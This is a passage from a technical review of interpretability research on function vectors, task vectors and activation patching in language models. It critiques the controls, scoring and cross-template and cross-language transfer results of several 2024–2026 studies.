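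*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to use patching to change whether a model carries a 1 while adding long numbers. Patching did not produce the complete expected answer for any of the 64 pairs of problems. The researchers could not determine whether the model lacks a separate representation of the carry or whether they had patched the wrong place.

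### A pre-specified test with letters, numbers and binary strings

Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, tried to meet a stricter standard by fixing the hypotheses, controls and criteria before seeing the data that would decide the result. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three domains of 16 symbols each: the integers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, and the four-digit binary strings. The domains are isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure under different names. In each domain, the model had to give the next item, the previous item or the mirror image (the last item when given the first, and so on).

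For an item $x$ in the donor domain, Shan subtracted the model's residual-stream state under operation $A$ from its state under operation $B$. The difference then went into a prompt from the recipient domain that asked for operation $A$:

$$h_R(A, \pi(x)) \leftarrow h_R(A, \pi(x)) + \big[h_S(B, x) - h_S(A, x)\big], \qquad \pi(x) = (x + 5) \bmod 16$$

Here $S$ is the donor domain, $R$ is the recipient domain and $\pi$ is a fixed shift. Let $x = 3$, $A$ be "next" and $B$ be "previous". The shift pairs 3 with item 8, the letter i. The recipient prompt asks for the letter after i, which is j, and a successful transplant should move the model toward h. Because of the shift, carrying over only the donor's answer, 2, would move it toward c instead.

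Shan compared each transplant with three kinds of controls. The first inserted the difference for a wrong operation, scaled to the same size. The second used 32 random vectors of that size. The third used four null procedures, such as replacing an activation with itself, to test whether patching alone changed anything. Their effects were all exactly zero.

Shan considered 36 candidates, one for each combination of two prompt wordings, three pairs of domains and six ordered pairs of operations. Shan used one set of runs to choose the layers and find promising candidates, and kept a separate set for confirmation. In the first set, the model solved the underlying tasks reliably enough for 12 candidates to qualify, and five of these passed the test. In the second, six qualified and three of these passed. Only one candidate passed in both sets, the change from "next" to "previous" between integers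 and letters. Its *p*-value was 0.007 after correction for testing 36 candidates. Repeating the test with different software gave the same estimates, which checks the code but not whether the result holds for new data or models.

For the successful candidate, the transplant covered 0.554 of the distance between the two operations on a log-probability scale. The wrong-operation control covered about 0.287, so the remaining 0.267 depended on using the right operation. With only random vectors as a control, the transplant's effect would have appeared to be 0.520, nearly twice as large. The operation-specific part was 0.375 in one direction between the two domains and 0.159 in the other.

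A simpler explanation fits this candidate. Going from "next" to "previous" always moves the answer back two places. If the model represents order similarly for numbers and letters, a vector meaning "two places back" would work without representing either operation. Changing "next" to "mirror image" would be a better test because the shift depends on the item. It moves the answer eight places forward for item 3 (from 4 to 12) but two places back for the matching item 8 (from 9 to 7). Four candidates that involved the mirror image passed in one set of runs, but none passed in both. Shan restricted the transplant to layers before the one where answers began to transfer strongly, which makes the simpler explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

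Shan's result meets part of Quirke's standard, since the transplant beat controls for size and for the wrong operation. The fixed criteria also left less room to select a favorable outcome, though the record of them is private. Shan scored only the difference in log-probability between two answers and did not report how often the top answer changed. If the model's original preferences for the two answers were equally strong, covering half the distance would leave them tied, so readers cannot tell from an average of 0.554 how often the model switched to the other operation.

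## Does the transplant carry the intended task?

Shan's transplant may have carried "two places back" instead of an operation. The same ambiguity affects any transplant that researchers judge by accuracy alone, because a vector can raise accuracy by making typical answers more likely, by signaling what form the answer should take, or by carrying a similar task that shares some answers with the intended one.

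### Reading a vector as a list of words

Todd and colleagues tested whether their function vectors work by promoting typical answers. When they converted the vectors into probabilities over GPT-J's vocabulary, the top tokens for the capitals, past-tense and plural vectors matched their tasks' answers. The past-tense vector's top tokens included "received", "changed" and "killed", and the plural vector's included "cards", "stocks" and "helmets". The antonym vector's top tokens included words about reversal, such as "counterpart" and "negate", while the French vector's were mostly fragments and stray symbols.

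If promoting these words is what makes a vector work, a different vector that promotes the same words should work too. The researchers built such vectors by optimization. They took the token distribution of the original vector, restricted it to the $k$ most probable tokens to get $Q_k$, and searched for

$$\hat v_k = \arg\min_v \mathrm{CE}\big(Q_k, D(v)\big)$$

Here $D(v)$ is the token distribution of a candidate vector $v$, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two distributions match. One version was fitted to the top 100 tokens and another to the whole vocabulary of about 50,000, and both fits were close. The table shows accuracy on zero-shot prompts.

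| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from whole vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalization | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

GPT-J scored about 5.5% on these tasks without any vector, so four of the six vectors rebuilt from 100 tokens had almost no effect. The capital-city task is the clearest exception. A hundred tokens can cover a good share of the world's capitals, and once the model favors capitals, it only has to pick the right one for the country. Much of the effect on this task may therefore come from promoting typical answers, though the results varied widely between runs.

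The last column is weak evidence that vocabulary is enough for French, even though the rebuilt vector recovered nearly all of the original accuracy. The 50,000 probabilities contain more than enough information to determine the direction of a vector with 4,096 entries, so a close match to them will reproduce most of the original vector, including any parts unrelated to promoting words. Comparing the two rebuilt versions is more useful, because it shows that the French vector doesn't depend on its top 100 tokens.

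In other models, even very effective vectors may not decode into relevant words. *Steerable but Not Decodable*, from April 2026, extends the vocabulary test to 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Its vectors are the average residual-stream state on prompts with examples minus the average on prompts without them. Vectors for the past tense, plurals and Spanish translation reached over 90% accuracy, but their top tokens were fragments such as "deo" and "aday". Depending on the model, only 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct answers to any item in the task. The vector for "first letter of the word" was a partial exception, since in Llama 3.1 8B it favored single characters, though not the right ones.

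The same study applied the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at each layer into token scores, to prompts without an added vector. The study counted the lens as successful if the correct answer was among the top ten tokens in more than 10% of cases. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, adding a vector worked but the lens failed at every layer. For capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, a vector added at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy, while the lens found the right capital in at most 5.6% of cases.

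A small neural network trained to read the answer from the activations succeeded in five of those ten combinations, so in those five the activations contained the answer in a form that the lens could not read. For the colors of objects, the network put the right answer among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time, but a control network trained on shuffled answers did at least as well. There are few common colors, so a network can do well by always guessing the same ones.

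A successful vector does not always make the answer readable partway through the model. Adding the color vector to the instruction-tuned Mistral model raised the lens's success rate from 1% to 92%. The capitals vector also worked in Llama 3.1 8B, but the lens's success rate there stayed below 8%.

These results count against the view that vectors work mainly by promoting answers, but they don't identify what the vectors carry instead. Every prompt in the study already named its task, as in "The opposite of {X} is". A vector extracted from prompts with examples might help mainly by signaling that a short, direct answer should come next. Adding a different task's vector to the same prompts would test this.

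### Month vectors that ignored the number of months

A forum post from August 2026 describes function vectors that passed three common checks even though they carried the wrong task. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-3B examples that moved a month forward by a fixed number $k$, so that with $k = 3$, March becomes June. They used Todd and colleagues' method to extract a vector for each $k$ from 0 to 11. They did this six times, drawing the examples from all 12 months or from a smaller set.

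All the vectors met the following conditions:

- **Competence.** The model could perform the task from the examples, including on months that did not appear in them.
- **Stability.** Vectors extracted from two separate halves of the prompts had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 or more.
- **Causal effect.** Adding the vectors to zero-shot prompts improved the answers. Even with the worst set, average accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.26, and the correct month became 3.3 times as likely.

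Yet the vectors from four of the six sets mostly made the model name a month next to the one in the query, whatever the value of $k$. If the query is March and the shift is five months, the correct answer is August, but these vectors mostly lead to February or April. With examples drawn only from September to December, 95% of the outputs were neighboring months, split about evenly between the month before and the month after.

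Average accuracy hid the problem because neighboring months are sometimes correct. Without a vector, the model simply repeated the month in the query. That is right only for $k = 0$, which gives an accuracy of 1/12, or 0.083. Now suppose that the vectors also produce the right answer for $k = 1$, the next month, and $k = 11$, the previous month, but fail for all nine other shifts:

$$\frac{3 \times 1 + 9 \times 0}{12} = 0.25$$

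This is close to the reported 0.26. The calculation is simplified, since vectors that produced one of the two neighbors at random would get $k = 1$ and $k = 11$ right only half the time. But it shows that accuracy can triple even if the vectors fail on every shift from 2 to 10.

To expose the error, the researchers defined a margin that sets the intended task against the suspected one:

$$m = P(\text{correct month}) - P(\text{neighbor of the queried month})$$

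They averaged the margin over shifts of 2 to 10 months, leaving out the three shifts for which the two tasks have the same or adjacent answers. A margin of 1 means that the vectors always perform the requested shift, and −1 means that they always produce a neighbor.

| Months used in the examples | Average number of distinct months per prompt | Accuracy with examples, weakest shift | Margin with the vectors |
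|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| A set of 9 | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

The researchers blame the small number of distinct months in each prompt. They also point out that the competence check favors the faulty vectors, because the model does better with six months than with twelve. That is true of this comparison, but accuracy falls again with four months, so higher competence does not always come with a smaller margin.

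The examples may have encouraged a "neighbor" vector because their months were adjacent, rather than because there were few of them. All four sets that produced faulty vectors were restricted to an unbroken run of months, and the other two sets were not. Repeating the experiment with January, April, July and October would help separate the two explanations.

The model correctly shifted months it had not seen in the examples, so the vectors' failure was not due to the model misunderstanding the task. The September–December vectors had a margin of exactly −1 even when the queries came from the same four months as the examples, so unfamiliar queries were not the cause either. The researchers tried 672 combinations of layers, strengths and other settings with the faulty vectors, and none gave a positive margin.

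So the model had inferred the number of months, but the vectors failed to convey it, possibly because they were so similar. A shared component made up 80–95% of the 12 vectors, and the number of months appeared only as a small correction. The shared component might mean something like "move along the calendar", which would produce a neighboring month whenever the correction is too weak.

The study also gives a reason to be cautious about random controls. The researchers set the chance level for their statistical tests in two ways, by generating random data and by shuffling the values of $k$ among the real vectors. Compared with the threshold from shuffled vectors, the one from random data was about 150 times too low for two of the tests and 100 times too high for another. Shuffled vectors keep the structure that all the real vectors share, so they better show what a meaningless result would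 look like.

This is a single forum post about one small model and one family of tasks, and the researchers devised the margin after seeing the faulty outputs. Hendel and colleagues' single-state method produced no working vectors for the middle shifts, even with all 12 months, so it could not serve as a comparison. The case still shows that a vector can pass all three checks and carry the wrong task, though how often this happens in other tasks is unknown.

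### Emotion without the specific emotion

A transplant may also carry something broader than the researcher intended. Keeman (2026) argues in *Whether, Not Which* that this happens with emotion. Keeman had models classify texts into eight emotions. Some texts contained emotion words such as "devastated", while others conveyed the emotion only through a situation, such as a widow's breakfast table. Keeman then copied activations from texts with emotion words into runs on texts without them.

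The transplant succeeded in 7 of 8 pairs (87.5%) at the best layer when donor and recipient expressed the same emotion, and in all 17 pairs when they expressed different emotions, such as rage and grief. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 53–98% and 82–100% respectively. Keeman concludes that the transplant carries a general signal that the text is emotional, and that the model then computes the specific emotion from the recipient.

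This conclusion depends on what counts as success, and the paper is inconsistent about it. In describing the method, Keeman counts a transplant as successful if the prediction shifts toward the donor's emotion. By that definition, a rage transplant that succeeded in a text about grief would have carried rage, the opposite of Keeman's conclusion. The conclusion makes sense only if success means the model correctly identified grief.

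The difference between the two success rates also provides little evidence, since it comes from one failed transplant. If one failure fell at random among the 25 pairs, it would have a 32% chance (8/25) of being in the same-emotion group. A more direct test would use donors that express no emotion. If these helped just as much, the transplant would not be carrying an emotional signal.

Keeman's other results give better support for separating the two kinds of information. Using early-layer activations, simple classifiers could distinguish emotional from neutral texts almost perfectly, even when the texts contained no emotion words. They gave 24 vivid but neutral stories an average probability of 4% of being emotional, so they were not just responding to rich detail. Removing the emotion words made classifiers slightly worse at telling the eight emotions apart, but they still did it well,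 so the activations also contained information about the specific emotion.

### The type of answer without the particular answer

Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, makes a similar distinction for in-context learning. A prompt that pairs people with sports shows what type of answer to give, which Kim calls the task schema, and which sport goes with which person, which Kim calls the binding. The study covers nine models with 370 million to 13 billion parameters and tests the two kinds of information with different transplants.

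For the schema, Kim copied the output of a late MLP from a prompt that paired names with foods into one that paired names with sports. Predictions shifted toward food in all 100 trials for each model. For the binding, Kim copied the whole residual-stream state from a prompt where Tim played basketball into one where he played tennis. The model answered "basketball" in 62% of cases. An analysis of what predicted success used 200 trials.

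The schema and binding transplants moved different parts of the model's state, and the study scored them differently. The schema transplant needed only to raise the combined probability of 50 food words, so it could score 100% without changing a single answer. The binding transplant had to change the top answer. The contrast between 100% and 62% therefore doesn't prove that there are two separate mechanisms, though Kim presents it as proof.

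The transplants would show that the mechanisms are separate only if each carried one kind of information without the other. The residual-stream transplant probably carries both, because the residual stream includes what the MLPs have written to it. A late MLP output might also work by promoting food words directly, without representing the task more abstractly. Kim took these outputs from about 75–92% of the way through the network, where function vectors had little effect in Todd and colleagues' experiments.

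A follow-up experiment on Llama 2 7B is more convincing. The task was to name the sound an animal makes, so the model had to choose a particular answer for each animal. Over 50 trials, adding a vector for this task raised the probability of the correct sound from 0.3% to 68.5%. A vector for a different task gave 0.5%, and a random vector of the same size gave 2.4%. These controls rule out a general disturbance as the cause. Kim also reports that the vectors worked on pairs that were not used to extract them, which suggests that they did more than promote a fixed set of answers.

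### Why one vector may hold less than the examples

The month vectors failed to convey something the model had inferred. Dong and colleagues argue that a task vector acts like one averaged example. If so, this failure is not surprising, because an average can lose information in the separate examples.

In their simplified transformer, each example is a pair of vectors, $x_i$ for the input and $y_i$ for the output. Leaving out a scaling factor, the model learns from the examples by forming the matrix

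$$W = \sum_i y_i x_i^\top$$

and answers a new query $x$ with $Wx$. Each term produces $y_i$ to the extent that the query resembles $x_i$. Several different examples can therefore send different queries to different answers.

A task vector combines the examples before the model uses them. With weights $\beta_i$, the result is a single pair, $\bar x = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and $\bar y = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$. The later layers then learn from this pair as if it were one example:

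$$\tilde W = \bar y\, \bar x^\top, \qquad \tilde W x = (\bar x \cdot x)\,\bar y$$

Whatever the query, the answer is now a multiple of $\bar y$, so the map has rank one.

The loss is easy to see in a task that switches the case of letters in both directions. Let the vector for "a" be $(1, 0)$ and the vector for "A" be $(0, 1)$, and give the model the examples "a → A" and "A → a". If it uses them separately, it forms

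$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$ into $(1, 0)$, as required. If the examples are averaged with equal weights, $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are both $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and

$$\tilde W = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix gives $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ for both letters. The output is equally close to "a" and "A", so the model should be right only by chance, about half the time.

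The real vector in Llama-7B came close to this. The table compares case switching with other two-way tasks, which mix examples of a task with examples of its reverse.

| Task | Vector, forward only | Vector, reverse only | Examples, both directions | Vector, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Present tense and gerund | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
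| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| English and French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

Case switching is the best test because the model made no mistakes when given the examples. For French, the model often failed even with the examples, so the vector's low score is less informative.

However, the theory cannot be the whole explanation. A rank-one map would also be unable to turn 26 lowercase letters into 26 different capitals, since all its outputs lie on one line, yet the vector for that task scored 0.91. The later layers presumably keep track of the letter using knowledge stored in their weights, and the vector specifies only the case. This fits the errors in the two-way task, which were mostly in the case rather than the letter.

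Measurements in language models also support the idea of an averaged example. Just before the layer where task vectors worked best, the final arrow drew information from the answers of all the examples. Changing one example altered the vector by roughly the amount the theory predicted, and later examples had more influence.

Dong and colleagues tested whether several averaged examples work better than one, using Llama-13B and prompts that contained one to four real examples. They extracted a separate task vector for every arrow in the prompt, each from a different set of ten examples, and replaced the states at all the arrows. The gains were small. On two-way tasks with four real examples, accuracy was 67.2% without vectors, 70.4% with one vector at the final arrow, and 72.5% with a vector at every arrow. Across all types of tasks, the additional vectors raised accuracy from 84.7% to 85.6%.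 The additional vectors therefore either failed to restore most of the information lost in averaging or supplied it in a form the model could not use.

### Replacing the vector with an operator

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, published in October 2026, go further by giving up the fixed vector. They start from what examples do to the output of an attention head. Let $w$ be the share of the head's attention that goes to tokens outside the examples, $u'$ the output the head would have if the examples were hidden, and $b$ what it reads from the examples. The actual output is then exactly

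$$u = w\,u' + b$$

If 70% of the attention goes to the examples, $w$ is 0.3, and the head outputs 30% of what it would have produced from the query alone, plus the contribution $b$ from the examples. Adding a fixed vector can imitate $b$, but it cannot scale down the output from the query.

The researchers measured $w$ and $b$ on 32 prompts that shared the same eight examples and averaged each. They then applied the averages in every layer when running zero-shot prompts. They call the full set of averages a task operator. The averages are fixed, but their effect depends on the query because $w$ multiplies the head's current output.

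The difference was largest on tasks that rearrange a sequence of letters. The table gives accuracy on 128 test items.

| Task | Model | Eight examples in the prompt | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert to uppercase | Qwen3-8B | 100% | 94.5% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Convert to uppercase | Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 88.3% | 50.8% | 100% |
| Reverse the order | Qwen3-8B | 67.2% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% |
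| Reverse the order | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 51.6% |
| Remove duplicates | Qwen3-8B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% |
| Remove duplicates | Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 28.1% |

Both models scored 0% on all three tasks without examples or an intervention. The task operator recovered most of the improvement that the examples produced. The vectors did reliably well only on the uppercase task, though one function vector scored only 50.8% there.

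The comparison does not show how much of this improvement comes from scaling, because a task operator also acts at many more positions than a vector, including the letters of the input and each letter the model generates. Most of the gain in reversing sequences came from covering more positions. In Qwen3-4B, an operator limited to the fixed words of the prompt, such as "Input:" and "Output:", reversed 7.8% of sequences correctly, compared with 39.1% for the full operator.

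Xiong and colleagues also tested the two parts of the operator separately at the fixed words. With only $w$ or only $b$, accuracy on the word and letter tasks fell to zero. They conclude that an addition alone is not enough. But in the same model, an ordinary function vector, which is also just an addition, scored 94.5% on the uppercase task. Using $b$ alone may have failed because they added it in every layer at once without scaling down the existing output.

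On grade-school math problems, the operator raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 37.9% to 75.8%, close to the 80.1% that the model reached with examples. With the task vector or the function vector, accuracy stayed below 42%. Some of the operator's improvement may come from carrying over a closing phrase rather than a method of reasoning. The scoring uses only the text after the words "The answer is", which appear in the examples but not in the zero-shot prompt, so a model that solved a problem correctly but ended its answer differently would get no credit. Scoring the answers regardless of their wording would show how much of the improvement comes from the phrase.

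## How far transplants work across wording, language, images and number of examples

A vector can encode the right task but work only in prompts similar to those it came from. Researchers have tested changes ranging from rewording a question to replacing a word with a photograph. The apparent difference between two prompts is a poor predictor of whether a transplant between them will work. For example, in Opiełka and colleagues' experiments, function vectors lost more of their effect when they were taken from English multiple-choice questions than when they were taken from French word lists.

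### Rewording the question

The largest test of wording is in *Steerable but Not Decodable*. For each of its 12 tasks, the researcher wrote eight templates, two in each of four styles. Natural templates read like ordinary sentences, such as "The opposite of {X} is", while symbolic ones look like code, such as "antonym({X}) =". The other two styles are direct questions and formal statements of the relation. The researcher extracted a vector with one template and inserted it into prompts that used another. This gave 56 ordered pairs of templates per task, or 4,032 across all the tasks and six models. Both templates in a pair had the same task and called for the same kind of answer, a short piece of text that the model had to produce itself.

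On average, accuracy was only 2 to 6 percentage points lower with a new template than with the original one, leaving out tasks on which the vectors barely worked at all. These are some of the results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task | No vector | Vector from the same template | Vector from another template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 8% | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| Antonym | 46% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
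| Plural | 45% | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Past tense | 50% | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| English to Spanish | 56% | 83.3% | 65.6% |

Capitals are the best evidence here, because the model rarely named one without the vector. For Spanish, the model was already right 56% of the time without the vector, which makes the loss from switching templates look smaller than it is. A vector from the same template added about 27 points, while one from another template added only about 10.

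Changing the style made no significant difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy averaged 42.4% when both templates had the same style and 43.8% when they had different styles, and the *p*-value was above 0.30 in all six models. The reported *t*-statistic of −0.36 for a difference of −1.4 points implies a standard error of about 3.9 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly −9 to +6 points, which rules out a large advantage for matching styles but not a small one.

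The template that supplied the vector mattered more. Antonym vectors from "Given the word {X}, the antonym is" reached 92% accuracy on their own template, while those from "{X} has the opposite meaning of" reached only 10%. Across the six models, a vector's accuracy on its own template correlated at 0.80 to 0.93 with its accuracy on the others. Most failures to transfer therefore seem to come from vectors that already performed poorly on their own template.

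These results do not necessarily conflict with the finding that function vectors for one concept are nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. None of the 96 templates offers lettered options, so the study never changes the answer format. It also removes some of the format from its vectors by subtracting the average state on prompts without examples in the same template, which cancels whatever those prompts share with the ones that have examples. Opiełka and colleagues' function vectors instead keep the full average output of each head.

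The scoring is also more forgiving. A run counted as correct if the expected word appeared anywhere in the output, which could be up to five tokens long for most tasks, so a vector that made the model start with a stray bracket or quotation mark could still pass. Opiełka and colleagues measured the probability of the next token, where a bracket counts as a failure.

The study also suggests that orthogonality between function vectors is weak evidence about whether they transfer. After accounting for task, a vector's cosine similarity to the recipient template's own vector explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variance in transfer. Two vectors can point in different directions and both work, so the main evidence that function vectors depend on answer format is what they make the model output, such as the bracket after "salty", rather than the angle between them.

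### Ten examples to one, and entirely different words

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) uses a task in which the meanings of the words don't affect the answer. Each example consists of three arbitrary tokens separated by carets. Under the ABA rule, the third token repeats the first, and under the ABB rule it repeats the second. The model gets some examples and then has to supply the third token for a new pair.

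Earlier work had traced this task to three groups of attention heads. Abstraction heads convert tokens into something like variables, induction heads predict which variable comes next, and retrieval heads retrieve the token that the variable stands for. Wessel found that mostly the same heads had the largest effects with one example as with ten, but the effects were up to eight times larger with ten. If more examples only strengthen a signal, a strong signal from a ten-example prompt should work when transplanted into a one-example prompt.

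In Gemma 2 2B, patching all three groups of heads from ten-example prompts into one-example prompts raised accuracy from 17% to 88% for ABA and from 57% to 93% for ABB, on 200 prompts per rule. The donor and recipient prompts had the same rule and layout, and the recipient's only example was also the donor's last example. Patching an equal number of heads from outside the circuit lowered accuracy slightly.

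Because the donor and recipient shared tokens, the donor's activations could have contained the answer. Patching only the retrieval heads, which handle the specific token, raised ABA accuracy to 67%. Wessel argues that injecting the answer would have raised it to 99%, the model's accuracy with ten examples, so the lower figure suggests that the model computed the rule. That does not follow, because a limited set of heads might carry only part of the answer.

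A second kind of donor is more informative because it followed the same rule as the recipient but shared no tokens with it, so it could not supply the answer. Wessel ran this control only for the induction heads. The table gives accuracy on one-example ABA prompts.

| Model | No patch | Induction heads, matching tokens | Induction heads, different tokens | Retrieval heads only | All three groups | Random heads |
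|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 67.0% | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 84.5% | 94.5% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 86.0% | 95.5% | 30.0% |

In Llama, the induction heads worked equally well with completely different tokens. In Gemma they kept 69% of their effect (37.5 of 54 points), and in Qwen they kept 52%. So these heads carry information about the rule that does not depend on particular tokens, but in the two smaller models, Gemma and Qwen, they also carry some token-specific information. It is unknown how much of the 88% would remain if the tokens were changed.

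Wessel also patched induction and retrieval heads into prompts with no examples. In Gemma, accuracy rose from 1% to 56% for ABA and from 8% to 73% for ABB. Each recipient prompt was just a pair of tokens, and given the same pair, the model repeated the first or second token depending on the donor's rule. Patching the induction heads alone gave 23% accuracy on ABA when the donor's tokens differed from the recipient's, compared with 31% when they matched.

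These controls don't rule out the simpler explanation that the heads carry the instruction "copy the token four places back" and don't represent a variable. Such heads would pass every test because the caret layout never changed, so the first token of the pair was always the same distance from the end of the prompt. Using recipient prompts with different separators, or with extra words between the tokens, would distinguish between the two explanations.

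### Negation in unseen sentences

Most transplant tasks map one word to another. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, asked whether vectors also work on whole sentences. In review sentences such as "I do not call customer service often", the two tasks were to extract the negation word ("not") and to mark its scope, the part of the sentence it negates ("call customer service often"). They extracted vectors from prompts with ten examples and tested them on new sentences in prompts without examples, using GPT-J and Qwen3-4B. The language and output format stayed the same.

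For the negation word, the vectors reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. These percentages cover only sentences the model had answered correctly when given ten examples. For scope, accuracy ranged from 0% to about 50%, depending on the model, the kind of vector and the output format.

The first result is weaker than it looks, because always answering "not" would be right for 64.7% of the original test sentences. With ten examples in the prompt, the two models scored 62.0% and 64.3%, so they may have learned little more than to answer "not". If so, nearly all the sentences that passed the filter would have "not" as their answer, and a vector that promoted "not" could score 90%. Separate results for sentences with "no" and "n't" would show whether the vector does more than that.

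The poor results for scope don't show that the models lack a representation of it. Two of the three formats require answers of several words, which are hard to control with a single vector. Given examples, Qwen3-4B bracketed the scope in 69.8% of sentences, so it had inferred much of the task in that format. Task vectors generally did better on scope than function vectors. Yanaka and Yamamoto tentatively attribute this to the difference between replacing a state and adding to it.

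### From one language to another

#### Translation vectors that promote several languages

*Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues, 2026) extracted function vectors from lists of English words translated into French, German or Spanish. It added each vector to prompts that had an English word but no examples, then checked how high the correct translations in ten languages ranked among the model's predictions. The input was always English, so only the target language changed.

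In all three models tested, which have 2 to 3 billion parameters, correct translations moved up the ranking in every language, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. In Gemma 2 2B, the vector raised the probability of the Italian *parola* for "password" by 11 percentage points and the Spanish *contraseña* by 3, although none of the vectors came from Italian examples. The translation directions shared six to eight of their top ten heads.

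This is good evidence of a translation signal common to many languages. But it also means the vector has lost part of its task, because the examples showed translation into French specifically. Opiełka and colleagues saw the same thing when Spanish vectors promoted French translations almost as much as French vectors did. The loss isn't total, since Todd and colleagues' French vector often got GPT-J to produce the right French word.

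Laiyk and colleagues also removed the vector's direction from the residual stream:

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot u)\,u, \qquad u = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the state's entire component along $u$. Correct translations then ranked lower in all the languages, while scores on general benchmarks changed by at most 3 points. This suggests that the direction matters for translation in particular. However, the researchers do not report adding a vector for another task. Such a vector might also have favored short, single-word answers and so raised the rank of some translations. A rise in rank may also have no visible effect, for example when a word moves from 10,000th to 5,000th place.

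Dong and colleagues found that vectors from examples that mixed translation into and out of English did much worse than vectors from examples in a single direction, so the signal may not cover both directions.

#### One word's meaning in another language

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, moved the meaning of a word rather than a task. In their illustration, the donor prompt is for translating "book" from German into Italian, and the recipient prompt is for translating "lemon" from French into Chinese. The prompts differ in the word and both languages but share the same template, number of examples and general task of translation.

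They first replaced the residual stream at the last token of the recipient, one layer at a time, in Llama 2 7B. The answer changed with the layer:

| Layer of the patch | Most likely answer | What came from the donor |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese | Nothing that affects the answer |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian (*limone*) | The output language |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian (*libro*) | The output language and the word |

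The middle row is the most informative, because neither prompt would lead to *limone* on its own. The model must have combined the donor's language with the recipient's word. The result also shows that, at the last token, the output language is determined several layers before the meaning of the word.

Next, they patched the activations at the position of the word to be translated, in a chosen layer and all later ones. The model now translated "book" into Chinese, so the patch transferred the meaning but not the donor's output language.

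That could still happen if the model stored a separate German version of each meaning and knew how to turn it into Chinese. To test for this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for "book" over five donor prompts with different language pairs. If a state is the sum of a shared meaning $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, the average keeps the meaning intact:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

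The model gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability when it received a state averaged across different language pairs than when it received a state from one pair. If each language had its own version of the meaning, averaging should have mixed those versions and made the translation worse. Averaging over five prompts with the same language pair brought no such gain, so the improvement did not come just from averaging out noise. Several other models, including Llama 2 70B and the multilingual Aya 23 8B, showed the same improvement.

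In the main experiment, one of the five donors had Chinese as its input language, so the average included the model's state for the word it had to produce, which could explain part of the gain. Dumas and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment that also changed the task. They took averaged states from donors with no English in them and inserted these into a prompt that asked for an English definition. The results were at least comparable to those from asking the model directly, by an automatic measure of similarity to dictionary definitions. All the words named simple things that can be drawn, so abstract or culture-specific concepts may behave differently.

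These layer-by-layer results also suggest why French function vectors carried French as well as the antonym relation. Researchers extract function vectors at the last token, where the output language is already present by the middle layers. Dumas and colleagues transferred the meaning without the language by copying activations from the word itself.

#### Swapping the operation, the word or the language

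*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes cross-language swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers worked with features, patterns of activity that a second, more interpretable network extracts from the model's activations. They prompted the model in English, French and Chinese for the opposite of "small". Of the 27 features they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts.

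They then changed one part of the computation at a time. In each language, they suppressed the antonym features and inserted synonym features taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in the language of the prompt. When they replaced the features for "small" with English-derived features for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the language of the prompt. Replacing the features that track the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

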